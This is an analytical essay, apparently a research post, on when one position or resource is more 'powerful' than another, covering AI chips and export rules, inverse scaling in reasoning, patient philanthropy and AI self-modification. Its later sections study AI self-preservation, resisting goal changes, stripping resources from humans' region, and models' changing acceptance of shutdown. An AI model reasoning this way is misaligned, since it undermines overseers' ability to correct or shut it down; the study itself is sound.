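The H200 dominates the H100 because it has the same arithmetic speed and more memory bandwidth, but it doesn't dominate for a buyer with a fixed budget. At the midpoints of the listed price ranges, $27,500 for the H100 and $32,500 for the H200, the H100 provides about 18 per cent more arithmetic per dollar and the H200 about 21 per cent more bandwidth per dollar. Dominance can also fail between versions of the same chip. The H100 NVL in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) performs 835 trillion operations and moves 3.9 trillion bytes per second, so it is slower than the SXM version at arithmetic but faster at reading memory.

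The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but 119 per cent of its memory bandwidth. Which matters more depends on what a language model is doing. The chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory before it can multiply by them. In training, or when the model reads a prompt, the chip processes many tokens (pieces of text) at once and can use each parameter it fetches for all of them, so arithmetic usually takes up most of the time. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before. To serve a single user, the chip has to fetch nearly all the parameters again for every token, and it does very little arithmetic with each. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) reports measurements on an H200 that fit this explanation. The large matrix multiplications reached the chip's arithmetic limit while the model read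 a prompt, but waited for data from memory while it wrote an answer for one user.

In a simple approximation called the roofline model, a chip's speed on a task is the smaller of its peak arithmetic speed and its bandwidth multiplied by the number of operations the task performs for each byte it fetches. The H100 reaches its arithmetic limit at 990/3.35, or about 296 operations per byte, and the H20 at 37. The two chips are equally fast at 148/3.35, or about 44 operations per byte. The H20 is up to 19 per cent faster on tasks below that number, and the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast on tasks above it.

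A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the chip performs two operations with it for each token, a multiplication and an addition. The number of operations per byte is therefore roughly the number of users for whom the chip is generating answers at the same time. So the H20 is faster for up to about 44 users, and the H100 is faster for more. Long conversations favour the H20, because the chip must also fetch a separate record of each user's conversation.

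### The mix of work that reverses the ranking

Most requests involve both reading and writing. For a single user, suppose the prompt has *p* tokens and the answer has *n*. Reading takes a time proportional to *p* divided by the chip's arithmetic speed, and writing takes a time proportional to *n* divided by its bandwidth. The two chips take equally long when

*p*(1/148 − 1/990) = *n*(1/3.35 − 1/4.0)

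which gives *p* ≈ 8.4*n*. The H20 is faster if the prompt is less than about 8.4 times as long as the answer. It would therefore be faster for a 1,000-token mathematics question that takes 8,000 tokens of reasoning, but slower for summarising a 10,000-token report in 500 tokens. When a chip serves eight users together, they share the cost of fetching parameters, and the H20 is faster only if the prompt is about as long as the answer or shorter.

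The H20 is more powerful than the H100 for a mixture of work if writing would take up more than 97 per cent of the H100's time. At that threshold, the same work would take up the H20's time differently, with 81 per cent spent on writing, because the H20 reads so slowly. A survey of how data centres divide their time would therefore need to record which chips they use.

These calculations assume that chips reach their peak speeds, which they often don't. In a test in *RPU* (2026), four H100s running a large model together used only 32 per cent of their peak bandwidth while writing. If the rest of the time went on delays that H20s would also suffer, the H20's saving on writing would shrink from about 16 per cent to 5 per cent, and the threshold would rise from 97 to 99 per cent of an H100's time. Reading speed also depends partly on bandwidth. In a simulation in *SPAD* (2025), cutting an H100's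 bandwidth by 40 per cent made it 17 per cent slower at reading prompts.

*SPAD* proposes building separate chips for reading prompts and writing responses. A data centre with both H100s and H20s could divide the work similarly, so a mix may do more than the same number of either chip alone. The number of chips also matters, since seven H20s have slightly more arithmetic speed than one H100 and over eight times its bandwidth. They therefore dominate it for any work that can be spread across seven chips without much delay.

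### What the export rules count

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so its officials also have to decide which chips are powerful. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which Compute Law Blog (2026) describes as a single number for a chip's computing power. TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, so memory bandwidth doesn't affect it. The H100 scores 990 × 16, or 15,840, and the H20 scores 148 × 16, or 2,368.

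The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at a TPP of 4,800 and also covered some chips that scored 2,400 or more. The H20 was well below the main threshold and just below the lower one. It also passed the rules' test of TPP per square millimetre of chip. A measure that counted only bandwidth would have ranked the H20 above the H100. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The same requirement applied to any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in communicating with other chips, so officials had started to count features that TPP leaves out.

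The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made memory bandwidth part of the test for more powerful chips. Since January 2026, the bureau has considered licences to export certain chips to China case by case. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's H200 is below both limits, with a TPP of 15,840 and a bandwidth of 4,800. Its newer B100 exceeds both, with about 28,800 and 8,000. The exporter must also meet other conditions, including independent testing in the United States, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

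If arithmetic and bandwidth have separate limits, nobody has to decide how much bandwidth is worth in units of arithmetic. A chip designer can't offset exceeding one limit by staying far below the other, as a weighted average would allow. But somebody still has to choose both limits, and a strict bandwidth limit makes more sense if the worry is running AI systems than if it is training them.

In November 2026, the bureau also began treating remote access to powerful AI chips as an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that Chinese companies can no longer rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad without a licence, and that existing suppliers have until 17 February 2027 to get one or cut off access. This closes a way to buy computing power without owning chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, thinks Chinese developers may respond by training their models at home and running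 them overseas.

Permission to export a chip doesn't guarantee its supply. On 17 November, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026).

### A chip that can do only one thing

Bitcoin-mining chips are a more extreme case. They repeatedly apply a fixed formula, called a hash function, to find a result that earns new bitcoins. A typical recent mining machine makes about 200 trillion attempts per second at 3,500 watts, or about 57 billion per joule of energy. A powerful gaming graphics card might make 10 billion attempts per second at 450 watts, or about 22 million per joule. On these rough figures, the mining machine is about 2,600 times as efficient. But it can't train a model, draw an image or add up a column of numbers.

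The weight on hashing at which the miner and the graphics card are equally powerful depends almost entirely on how we score hashing. If the better machine for each goal scores 1, the miner scores 1 for hashing and 0 for everything else, while the graphics card scores almost 0 for hashing and 1 for everything else. They are then equally powerful when hashing has half the weight. If the graphics card scores 1 for every goal, the miner scores 2,600 for hashing and has more general power once hashing has more than 1/2,600 of the weight, or about 0.04 per cent.

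Neither threshold is very informative, because hardly anyone wants hashes for their own sake. Miners want the money, which they can spend on other goals. Suppose, with invented prices, that a mining machine earns $5 a day after paying for electricity. A graphics card earns its owner $4 a day in rent, but renting one costs $6 a day because the rental company keeps the difference. For goals that need only money, the mining machine is more powerful, since it provides $5 a day and the card provides $4. For goals that need a day of graphics processing, the card is more powerful, since it provides $6 worth and the mining machine's earnings buy $5 worth. The threshold is again one half, but this time it compares goals that matter to the owners.

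As with cash and a specialised machine, a reversal is possible only while the miner's earnings are between the $4 that a card's owner receives and the $6 that a renter pays. Those earnings depend on the price of bitcoin and on how many other people are mining. If the miner takes in $10 and spends $5 on electricity, halving the price of bitcoin wipes out the $5 profit. The graphics card would then be more powerful, but this wouldn't count as a reversal, because the weights haven't changed.

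### Whether more computing can hurt

An owner can leave a spare chip switched off. When an owner can give up or ignore a resource without penalty (*free disposal*), having more computing power of the same kind is never worse for any goal. However, AI models sometimes give worse answers after doing more computation.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models that write out their reasoning before answering, using tasks designed to show this. In the simplest task, the models are given two things, such as an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and must say how many fruits there are, which is always two.

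| Task | Model | Shortest reasoning | Longest reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant mathematics | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | 85–90% |
| Counting, with five pieces of irrelevant mathematics | DeepSeek R1 | 70% | 30% |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Claude Opus 4 | nearly 100% | about 80% |

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Claude Opus 4 at first relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor, but with more reasoning it gave more weight to sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely fixed this. The effects varied between models. On the counting task with irrelevant code, OpenAI's o3 improved when the researchers told it to reason for longer. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did no harm.

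Models also answered questions about being switched off. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted it in 47 per cent of its answers, down from 60, while o3 accepted it in 76 per cent, up from 72. The extra computation changed which goal the models expressed, so the effect isn't simply a loss of ability.

Some of these results come from models that had no free disposal, because one version of the prompt gave them a token budget and required them to use all of it. That is like making the owner of a spare chip run it and act on its output. But a second version let models use less than the whole budget, and Claude models still did worse on the counting tasks with larger budgets, though Opus 4 lost less accuracy when the distraction was code. A third version didn't mention a budget, and the researchers sampled five answers to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones.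 On a set of logic puzzles, the longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. This comparison can't show that length caused the errors, because a model that gets confused early may write more as a result. When the researchers set the budget themselves, four of the nine models got better at the same puzzles with more reasoning.

Free disposal therefore requires the model to recognise when it should stop, as well as having permission to stop. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) estimated how much this ability could improve accuracy by interrupting models partway through their reasoning and asking for an answer. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 per cent on average, but only someone who already knows the answer can stop there. The estimate is also generous because it gives full credit for lucky early guesses.

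*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found in a similar experiment with six open-weight models that full reasoning was 9 percentage points less accurate than stopping at the best point. The gap was 17 points on difficult science questions and 2 on a set of mathematics problems. Some of this gap is probably luck too, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to look better than it really is.

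Guan and colleagues then compared three kinds of control over reasoning. A system could decide in advance whether to reason at all, set a limit for each question, or decide when to stop while reasoning. With perfect choices, more freedom never made the result worse, as expected if having more options can't hurt. The real methods they tested all fell short of this ideal.

Suppose that long reasoning raises a model's score on hard problems by 30 points and lowers its score on trivial ones by 12. If the model must always reason at length, its overall score improves only when hard problems have more than 12/42, or about 29 per cent, of the weight. If it can recognise the trivial ones and answer them at once, it gains the 30 points without losing the 12, and its overall score improves however small the weight on hard problems.

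Newer commercial models mostly benefit from more reasoning or are unaffected by it. In the computer-use tasks of *CLASHarness* (2026), going from low to high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 7 percentage points, made no significant difference to Claude Opus 5's, and lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's by 10.5 points. Higher effort can also make a model run out of steps more often. With a limit of 20 steps per attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 ran out in 0.8 per cent of attempts at low effort and 6.2 per cent at high effort.

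*Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 0.156 without reasoning and 0.942 at its highest setting on a task about resolving ambiguous references. Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models each got worse at one of the increases in effort. In *FutureSim* (2026), GPT 5.5 forecast world events better with more effort, but its highest setting brought no further gain.

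Training can change whether extra reasoning helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes a model for understanding sound whose accuracy fell sharply when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning and penalised needless length, its accuracy rose with more reasoning, peaking at 77.1 per cent after only 35 to 40 tokens.

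## Saving resources or spending them

An owner can run a chip again tomorrow but can spend money only once. Someone who spends their savings gives up the choice of other projects and has only what they bought. Saving seems to give more power partly for this reason and partly because some measures of power ignore what the purchase achieved.

### Credit for what a purchase achieves

Suppose two towns have each saved enough for a fireworks display. One holds its display this year, and the other keeps its money until next year. Take a goal that gives a reward of 1 in the year of a display and 0 in every other year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the town that waits has a POWER of 0.1 for this goal. The town holding its display has a POWER of 0, although it has fully satisfied the goal, because POWER leaves out the reward of an agent's current state.

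If the towns want a footbridge instead, and the goal gives a reward of 1 for every year the bridge stands, both have a POWER of 1. One town has a bridge now and the other can have one from next year, so both can have a bridge in every future year. Spending no longer counts as a loss, because the bridge keeps producing value. But POWER still doesn't count the extra year that the first town has its bridge.

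Leaving out what a town has already achieved makes sense when asking what it can still do, but not when asking whether saving or spending serves more goals, or which of them an agent will choose. A town council deciding whether to hold a display will take the display into account. If we count everything from the moment of the decision, holding the display now scores 1 and holding it next year scores 0.9. The comparisons below count scores this way.

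### Choosing among three projects

Suppose an agent has enough resources for one project. Only project 1 is available now. Projects 2 and 3 become available one period later, and project 1 remains available. For a random goal, each project's value is an independent draw between 0 and 1.

Spending now on project 1 is worth 1/2 on average. The best of three draws averages 3/4, so waiting is worth 3/4 times the discount factor γ. The two are equal when γ is 2/3. When γ is 0.9, waiting is worth 0.675, so it has more general power.

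Economists call the benefit of being able to choose later *option value*. Here it is 1/4 before discounting, the difference in value between the best of three projects and an average one. The same numbers apply to an agent that could fund any of the three today but won't know until next period which one suits its goal. If it already knew, waiting would only delay the payoff.

Now give a weight of *e* to the narrow goal that only project 1 matters and is worth 1. At a discount factor of 0.9:

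- general power of spending now = *e* + (1 − *e*)/2
- general power of waiting = 0.9*e* + 0.675(1 − *e*)

Spending scores 0.1 higher than saving on the narrow goal and 0.175 lower on the random goals, so it becomes the more powerful position when the narrow goal's weight exceeds 0.175/0.275, or about 0.64.

| Discount factor | Average value of waiting with random goals | Share of random goals for which waiting is better | Weight on project 1 at which the two tie |
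|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.450 | 40% | none: spending is already ahead |
| 0.7 | 0.525 | 47% | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.600 | 53% | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 | 60% | 0.64 |
| 0.95 | 0.713 | 63% | 0.81 |

Whenever the discount factor is between 2/3 and 3/4, such as 0.7, waiting has the higher average, although spending is better for most goals.

The threshold of 0.64 is high because an agent that waits can still fund project 1 later and get 0.9. If project 1 is available only today, waiting scores nothing on the narrow goal and averages 0.6 on the random ones, where the agent funds the better of the two remaining projects. The threshold then falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

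An agent that has the money and is free to spend or wait does better still. Its average is 1/2 + γ²/4, or about 0.70 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. This position dominates both having just bought project 1 and having to wait, because the agent can choose whichever is better for its goal. So a reversal requires a forced delay, since having unspent money does not by itself make a position less powerful.

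In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes a similar choice with a longer series of prizes. Each day an agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, the first prize is unlikely to be better than all the later ones, so the agent will probably wait. If there are three prizes and the agent doesn't mind waiting, the probability that it waits on the first day is two thirds.

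This preference for waiting depends on being able to choose later. Gallow also proves that in a one-off decision, randomly chosen desires are equally likely to favour either of two options. So if delay has no downside, an agent with such desires is as likely to prefer project 1 today as a binding order for project 2 next period.

### Growth and the risk of loss

Savings can grow, and they can also disappear. Suppose that they earn a return of *r* over the period if they survive, that the chance of losing them all is *p*, and that a project's value is proportional to the money spent on it. Let

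*k* = γ(1 + *r*)(1 − *p*).

With random goals, waiting is then worth 3*k*/4 on average, which equals the average value of spending when *k* is 2/3. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no growth, waiting is worth more on average if the chance of loss is below 26 per cent. A return of 5 per cent raises that limit only to 29 per cent.

If *k* is above 1, waiting is better even for an agent that cares only about project 1, so waiting dominates. A 20 per cent return and a 5 per cent chance of loss, for example, make *k* about 1.03. Spending now can never dominate in this model, because an agent that wants only project 2 has to wait for it. Even if *k* is 0.6, waiting is better once project 2 has more than about 8 per cent of the weight.

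But many goals don't benefit from extra money. If project 1 has a fixed price and can't be worth more than 1, the 20 per cent return adds nothing to it, and waiting scores only 0.9 × 0.95, or 0.855. Waiting no longer dominates, and spending has more general power once the narrow goal has more than about 65 per cent of the weight.

Gallow's example of such a goal is delivering a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. An agent with only this goal could hoard resources or develop advanced technology first, but that would just delay the delivery. Gallow makes the same point about trying to become a billionaire, which would take more time than the money is worth.

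### Gathering resources before using them

The milk example depends on delay having a downside. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) analyses a case where it has none. The agent acts in a universe divided into regions. At each step it allocates its resources among them, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. When the agent stops, it adds up the scores for the regions' final states.

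The agent has free disposal in this model, so extra resources never hurt. Delay is not discounted either, so gathering resources first hurts the agent only if doing so uses something up or damages a region the agent cares about. But resources left over at the end score nothing in themselves, so the agent should gather them in order to spend them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares first consider a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score. If the agent can gather resources there without permanently using up any of its own, and those resources would let it score higher elsewhere, then every optimal plan involves gathering them. The result extends to regions the agent cares about a little. If the resources would add 5 points elsewhere and nothing that happens in the region can change the agent's score by more than 3, the agent is certain to gather them. Doubling the weight on the region raises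 that limit to 6, which is more than the 5 points gained, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will gather them.

They illustrate this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. Its final score is the number of 1s, weighted by region. Suppose a forest with a weight of 1 contains a single 1, and a city with a weight of 3 contains a single 0. The agent destroys the forest's bit and uses the energy to change the city's bit to 1, which raises its score from 1 to 3. If the weights were swapped, it would leave the forest alone.

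If we add a lake with a weight of 2 that contains a single 0, the agent destroys the lake's bit instead and finishes with a score of 4. It does this even though the lake has more weight than the forest, because the forest's bit is already a 1. What the agent uses up therefore depends on the bits' current values as well as the weights.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a powerful AI system with no preferences about the region where humans live would strip it of resources unless doing so used more resources than it yielded. They acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic, because it finds the best plan without any limit on its reasoning and exists outside the universe it acts on. Gallow gives reasons to doubt that extra options are always harmless. More options take longer to consider, and having more than other people can cause resentment and competition.

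### When resources are the goal

An agent's reward can also depend directly on its resources. Turner considers a system that learns to play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather minerals and gas to build armies. Its reward is a weighted sum of the resources it has at the end of the game. If any weight is positive, Turner expects the system to learn to gather as much of that resource as possible. If all weights are negative, it should learn to throw its resources away and stop gathering, and it then has no reason to avoid losing the game. If all weights are zero, it learns nothing and soon loses.

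Turner's other example uses Minecraft, a game about mining and building. The reward depends on how much iron ore and coal is in chests near the starting point after two days of game time. A system with a positive weight on either material should learn to stay alive and fill the chests, if it learns well enough. A system with only negative weights won't hoard anything in them.

Negative weights change what the system does with its resources, but they don't necessarily make a rich position worse than a poor one. Suppose one StarCraft player has 1,000 minerals, another has none, and neither can gather more. If a goal rewards minerals, the rich player scores 1,000 and the poor player 0. If a goal penalises them, the rich player can discard everything and both score 0. The rich position is therefore at least as good under either goal.

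This relies on free disposal. If the game is nearly over and the rich player has time to discard only 300 minerals, they score −700 on the goal that penalises minerals. The poor player then has more general power if that goal has more than about 59 per cent (1,000/1,700) of the weight.

### Giving now or later

Philanthropists must choose whether to save their money or spend it. According to 80,000 Hours' *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*, $1,000 invested at 5 per cent a year would grow to about $125,000 in 100 years and $17 million in 200. In *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), the economist Philip Trammell argues that patient donors should invest most of their money in most circumstances.

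The growth figures leave out the risk of losing the money. With a 2 per cent chance each year of losing everything, the average after a century would be only about $17,000. A risk of about 4.8 per cent a year would cancel the growth.

Donors often include such a risk in their discount rate, which can hide what they disagree about. One donor may discount the future by 2 per cent a year because the foundation might fail, and another because they care less about future people. Both will make the same choice, but evidence that foundations are safe should change only the first donor's mind.

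#### Disagreements about returns, prices and risk

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* compares spending $10 billion now with investing it for 100 years. At $5,500 per life, the upper end of the charity evaluator GiveWell's estimates, spending it now would save about 1,818,000 lives. Invested at a return of 7 per cent, it would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries are by then as rich as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the money would save only 1,157,000 lives.

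The essay describes this result as very sensitive to assumptions about economic growth. It is just as sensitive to the return. Waiting would save as many lives as giving now if the return were about 7.5 per cent a year, or if it were 7 per cent and the future cost per life were about $4.8 million. Two donors who give every life equal weight can therefore disagree about when to give because they expect different returns or prices.

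A newer version of the dispute concerns donors who expect an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Tom Davidson discuss the case for donors saving most of their money until then. Investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and AI systems that can replace human workers would remove the hiring problems that make it hard for charities to expand.

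Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports MacAskill's estimate that a large donor might give 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, and argues for 30 to 50 per cent. Manifund accepts that returns could be very high but expects total philanthropic funding to grow faster, because many future donors already own shares in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of this year's funding. If everyone's money grows tenfold, the donor will have $10 billion, but others will be giving $1 trillion a year.

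The donor's share would fall from 50 per cent to about 1 per cent. Waiting would make the donation about 50 times less effective if its impact depends on its share of all funding, as Manifund assumes, but ten times more effective if its impact depends on the amount given. Which assumption is correct is a factual question about how much a charity can achieve with extra money when it already has plenty.

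Manifund also argues that organisations need time to learn and to build trust, so money given now creates better opportunities later. MacAskill partly agrees, and worries that the case for waiting could fail if good philanthropy requires experience that can only be gained slowly, however much AI labour is available.

Donors also disagree about how long money will remain useful. *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines* assumes that money will stop mattering after the singularity, a point of runaway AI progress. It recommends spreading donations evenly over the time left, because early gifts can have compounding effects and later ones benefit from better information. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five or ten years, this means giving 15 per cent of the starting sum each year for five years and 5 per cent a year after that. With a median estimate of seven years,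 the first year's donation is about 20 per cent. Forethought's discussion, by contrast, doesn't treat the arrival of highly capable AI as a deadline for spending.

That model leaves out investment returns, and its author assumes about 5 per cent a year after inflation. A commenter thinks 50 to 100 per cent is reasonable for funds that specialise in AI, based on their past performance. The author replies that investors can all see that performance, so prices should already reflect it. Over ten years, money grows about 1.6 times at 5 per cent and 58 times at 50 per cent, so whether to wait could easily depend on which estimate is right.

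Relying on AI shares also makes a crash more costly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude and would have guessed higher, if anything. A 10 per cent chance of an 80 per cent loss lowers the average value of the shares by 8 per cent. Another person Chen consulted suggested that the loss might matter less, because funding for AI safety could be worth much less after a crash.

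#### Disagreements about whose interests count

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* also argues that a donor should give poor people the money now, since they could invest it themselves. If they would rather spend it on food or medicine, that is probably better for them. Trammell replied in the comments that people tend to favour the present over the future and to care less about their descendants than about themselves. A donor who wants to do what is best for all generations should therefore be more patient than today's recipients would like.

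This is a disagreement about weights. Suppose that, after allowing for returns, prices and risk, a gift would do 100 units of good for people alive today or 150 for people living in 50 years. Giving now is better if present people have more than 60 per cent of the weight. Discounting future people's interests by 1 per cent a year gives present people about 62 per cent, so giving now is better, but discounting by half a per cent gives them about 56 per cent, so waiting is better.

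Trammell's argument doesn't require waiting a full century, and it allows for a significant risk each year that a government will seize the money. The critic thinks governments would almost certainly ban patient foundations that became very rich. That is a prediction about risk, but the critic also values recipients' freedom to control their own money. A donor who gives that freedom enough weight could favour giving now even if the foundation were perfectly safe.

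The dispute about saving for an intelligence explosion also involves how goals are weighted. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* suggests that MacAskill thinks futures in which humanity survives vary enormously in value. On that view, helping to bring about the best of them could be worth more than preventing a catastrophe.

Suppose catastrophe scores 0 and an ordinary future scores 1. Money spent now shifts one percentage point of probability from catastrophe to an ordinary future. Money spent later shifts half a percentage point from an ordinary future to the best one. Waiting is better if the best future scores more than 3. Donors who agree on both probabilities could still disagree about that score, and therefore about whether to wait.

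Donors who weight goals differently can also affect when others give. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest cases, patient donors spend nothing early on and impatient donors spend nothing later. A patient donor may therefore save partly because others are funding the cause now, and might give sooner if they stopped.

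## Staying in operation or modifying oneself

A donor who invests gives up some good now to do more later. An AI system faces a similar choice when it can upgrade itself, except that the upgrade may leave it unable to do anything. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises Omohundro's 2008 argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason both to become more efficient and to avoid shutdown, since a disabled system makes no further progress. These aims can conflict, because upgrading often requires the system to stop work and risk being disabled.

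Suppose an agent produces 1 unit of something an hour. It can instead go offline for 10 hours for an upgrade, which has a 0.9 chance of doubling its speed and a 0.1 chance of leaving it permanently unable to work. If its goal is to produce as much as possible in *T* hours, staying in operation yields *T* units. Upgrading yields an expected 0.9 × 2 × (*T* − 10) units when *T* is more than 10. Upgrading is therefore better only for goals that run longer than 22.5 hours.

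Most of this delay comes from the time offline. If the upgrade were certain to work, the break-even point would fall only to 20 hours, whereas an instant upgrade with the original risk would raise expected output for every deadline. With a 0.6 chance of success, the break-even point rises to 60 hours, and with a chance of 0.5 or less, the upgrade never raises expected output.

The time left also determines how much an agent would sacrifice to keep running. This agent would give up at most 12 units to avoid being switched off with 12 hours left, but up to 68.4 units, its expected output if it upgrades, with 48 hours left. *The Shutdown Problem* proves a related result, that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether anyone presses its shutdown button.

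### Two deadlines and three ways to score them

Now suppose one goal is due in 12 hours and another in 48. The table shows the value of staying and of upgrading under three ways of scoring the same output.

| Score | 12 hours: stay | 12 hours: upgrade | 48 hours: stay | 48 hours: upgrade | Weight on the short goal at which the two tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 12 | 3.6 | 48 | 68.4 | 0.71 |
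| Units per hour | 1 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.43 | 0.38 |
| Fraction of the better result | 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.30 |

When the goals are weighted equally, staying averages 30 units and upgrading averages 36, so upgrading gives more general power. When scored as fractions, staying averages 0.85 and upgrading 0.65, so staying gives more.

The threshold moves so far because the long goal involves much larger numbers. In raw units, upgrading gains 20.4 on the long goal and loses 8.4 on the short one, so the short goal needs 20.4/8.4, or about 2.43, times as much weight as the long goal to balance it. Scoring by fractions divides results on the short goal by 12 and results on the long goal by 68.4. This choice of scale again acts as a hidden weight, making a unit produced for the short goal count 5.7 times as much as a unit produced for the long one. The short goal then needs only 2.43/5.7, or about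 0.43, times as much weight as the long goal, which is 30 per cent of the total.

The right scale depends on what the units are for. If each unit is a dose of medicine that helps one patient, raw units make sense, because a patient treated under the long goal matters as much as one treated under the short goal. If the goals belong to two customers whose satisfaction counts equally, fractions are more reasonable.

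Some goals don't reward extra output. If the agent has to deliver 40 units within 48 hours, it is certain to succeed by staying in operation, and an upgrade would only add a 10 per cent chance of failure. If it has to deliver 60 in that time, it can't succeed without the upgrade. Goals with the same deadline can therefore favour different choices.

A backup copy of the agent prevents the reversal if it keeps working during the upgrade and carries on should the upgrade fail. Upgrading then yields an expected 13.8 units in 12 hours and 82.2 in 48, and it never produces less than staying would. Upgrading therefore dominates staying under any weighting or scaling of these goals.

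### Survival and chance

Every goal in this example favours more output, whereas Gallow's random desires attach an independent value to each possible result, so producing 76 units is no more likely to appeal to the agent than producing 12. Gallow finds no general bias towards self-improvement under this assumption, and suggests there may even be a slight bias against it. An agent choosing among several options is more likely to prefer those that leave less to chance, and an agent that enhances its own intelligence may find it hard to predict what it will do afterwards.

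The effect can be small. Suppose an agent can stay as it is, with one certain result, or choose either of two upgrades, each with a 0.9 chance of one result and a 0.1 chance of another. If the results' values are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, staying is best for about 34 per cent of goals and each upgrade for about 33 per cent. All three options have the same average value, but staying has a slight advantage because averaging over two results makes extreme values less common, and the best of three options usually has a fairly extreme value.

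An agent that wants more choices won't necessarily try to stay alive either. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives the roulette, it faces the same choice again. Suppose there are at most ten rounds and the agent commits to a complete plan at the start. There are eleven plans, since it can take the safe option in any round or never take it, and ten of them begin with roulette. An agent equally likely to adopt each plan survives about 47 per cent of the time, although taking the safe option in the first round would guarantee its survival.

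As with Dreamland, this result depends largely on how the outcomes are described. Each number of rounds played is treated as a separate outcome that the agent might value for its own sake. If the agent's goals instead depend only on whether it lives or dies, half of the random goals favour taking the safe option at once.

### When changing goals serves them

An agent can also modify what it wants. Bostrom and Omohundro both expect intelligent systems to resist this, because a system that stops pursuing a goal is less likely to achieve it. Gallow gives a counterexample in which an agent currently wants to push the left of two buttons. Pushing it gives the agent the sole goal of pushing the right button as many times as possible, and pushing the right button gives it the sole goal of pushing the left one as many times as possible.

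If each version of the agent pushes the button it wants at the time, the agent alternates between left and right. Three of five pushes are on the left, as the original goal requires. To keep that goal throughout, the agent would have to push right every time and would score nothing.

The case is unusual because the action the agent wants to perform changes its goal. Gallow's more general model gives a different result. In it, an agent can either keep its desires and later choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will lead it to choose *a*. If it cares only about the prizes, keeping its desires dominates, because it loses nothing if it prefers *a* and gains if it prefers *b*.

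The agent might also care whether its desires have changed, so that getting *a* with the old desires and getting *a* with the new ones are different outcomes. Changing its desires then leads to one outcome, while keeping them allows a choice of two. Gallow shows that random desires favour keeping more than half the time. If all three outcomes have independent values from the same distribution, the share is two thirds, because each outcome is equally likely to be the best and keeping makes two of them available.

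With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, keeping one's current desires averages 2/3 and changing them averages 1/2. These averages are the same as in the shutdown example, so the reversal threshold is too. Changing has more general power once the narrow goal of having new desires gets more than 1/7 of the weight.

Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list but proves the result only for this decision. The mechanism seems likely to apply to many other decisions. However, Gallow doesn't assign probabilities to the decisions an AI system might face, so the model can't show how common the exceptions are.

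One common exception may be a change of goals that comes with an improvement in ability. Suppose an upgrade immediately doubles an agent's speed, but the new version will spend only part of its time on the original goal. Judged by that goal, the upgrade is worthwhile if the new version spends more than half its time on it. An agent could therefore accept a partial change of goals to better serve its current goal.

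### The timing problem

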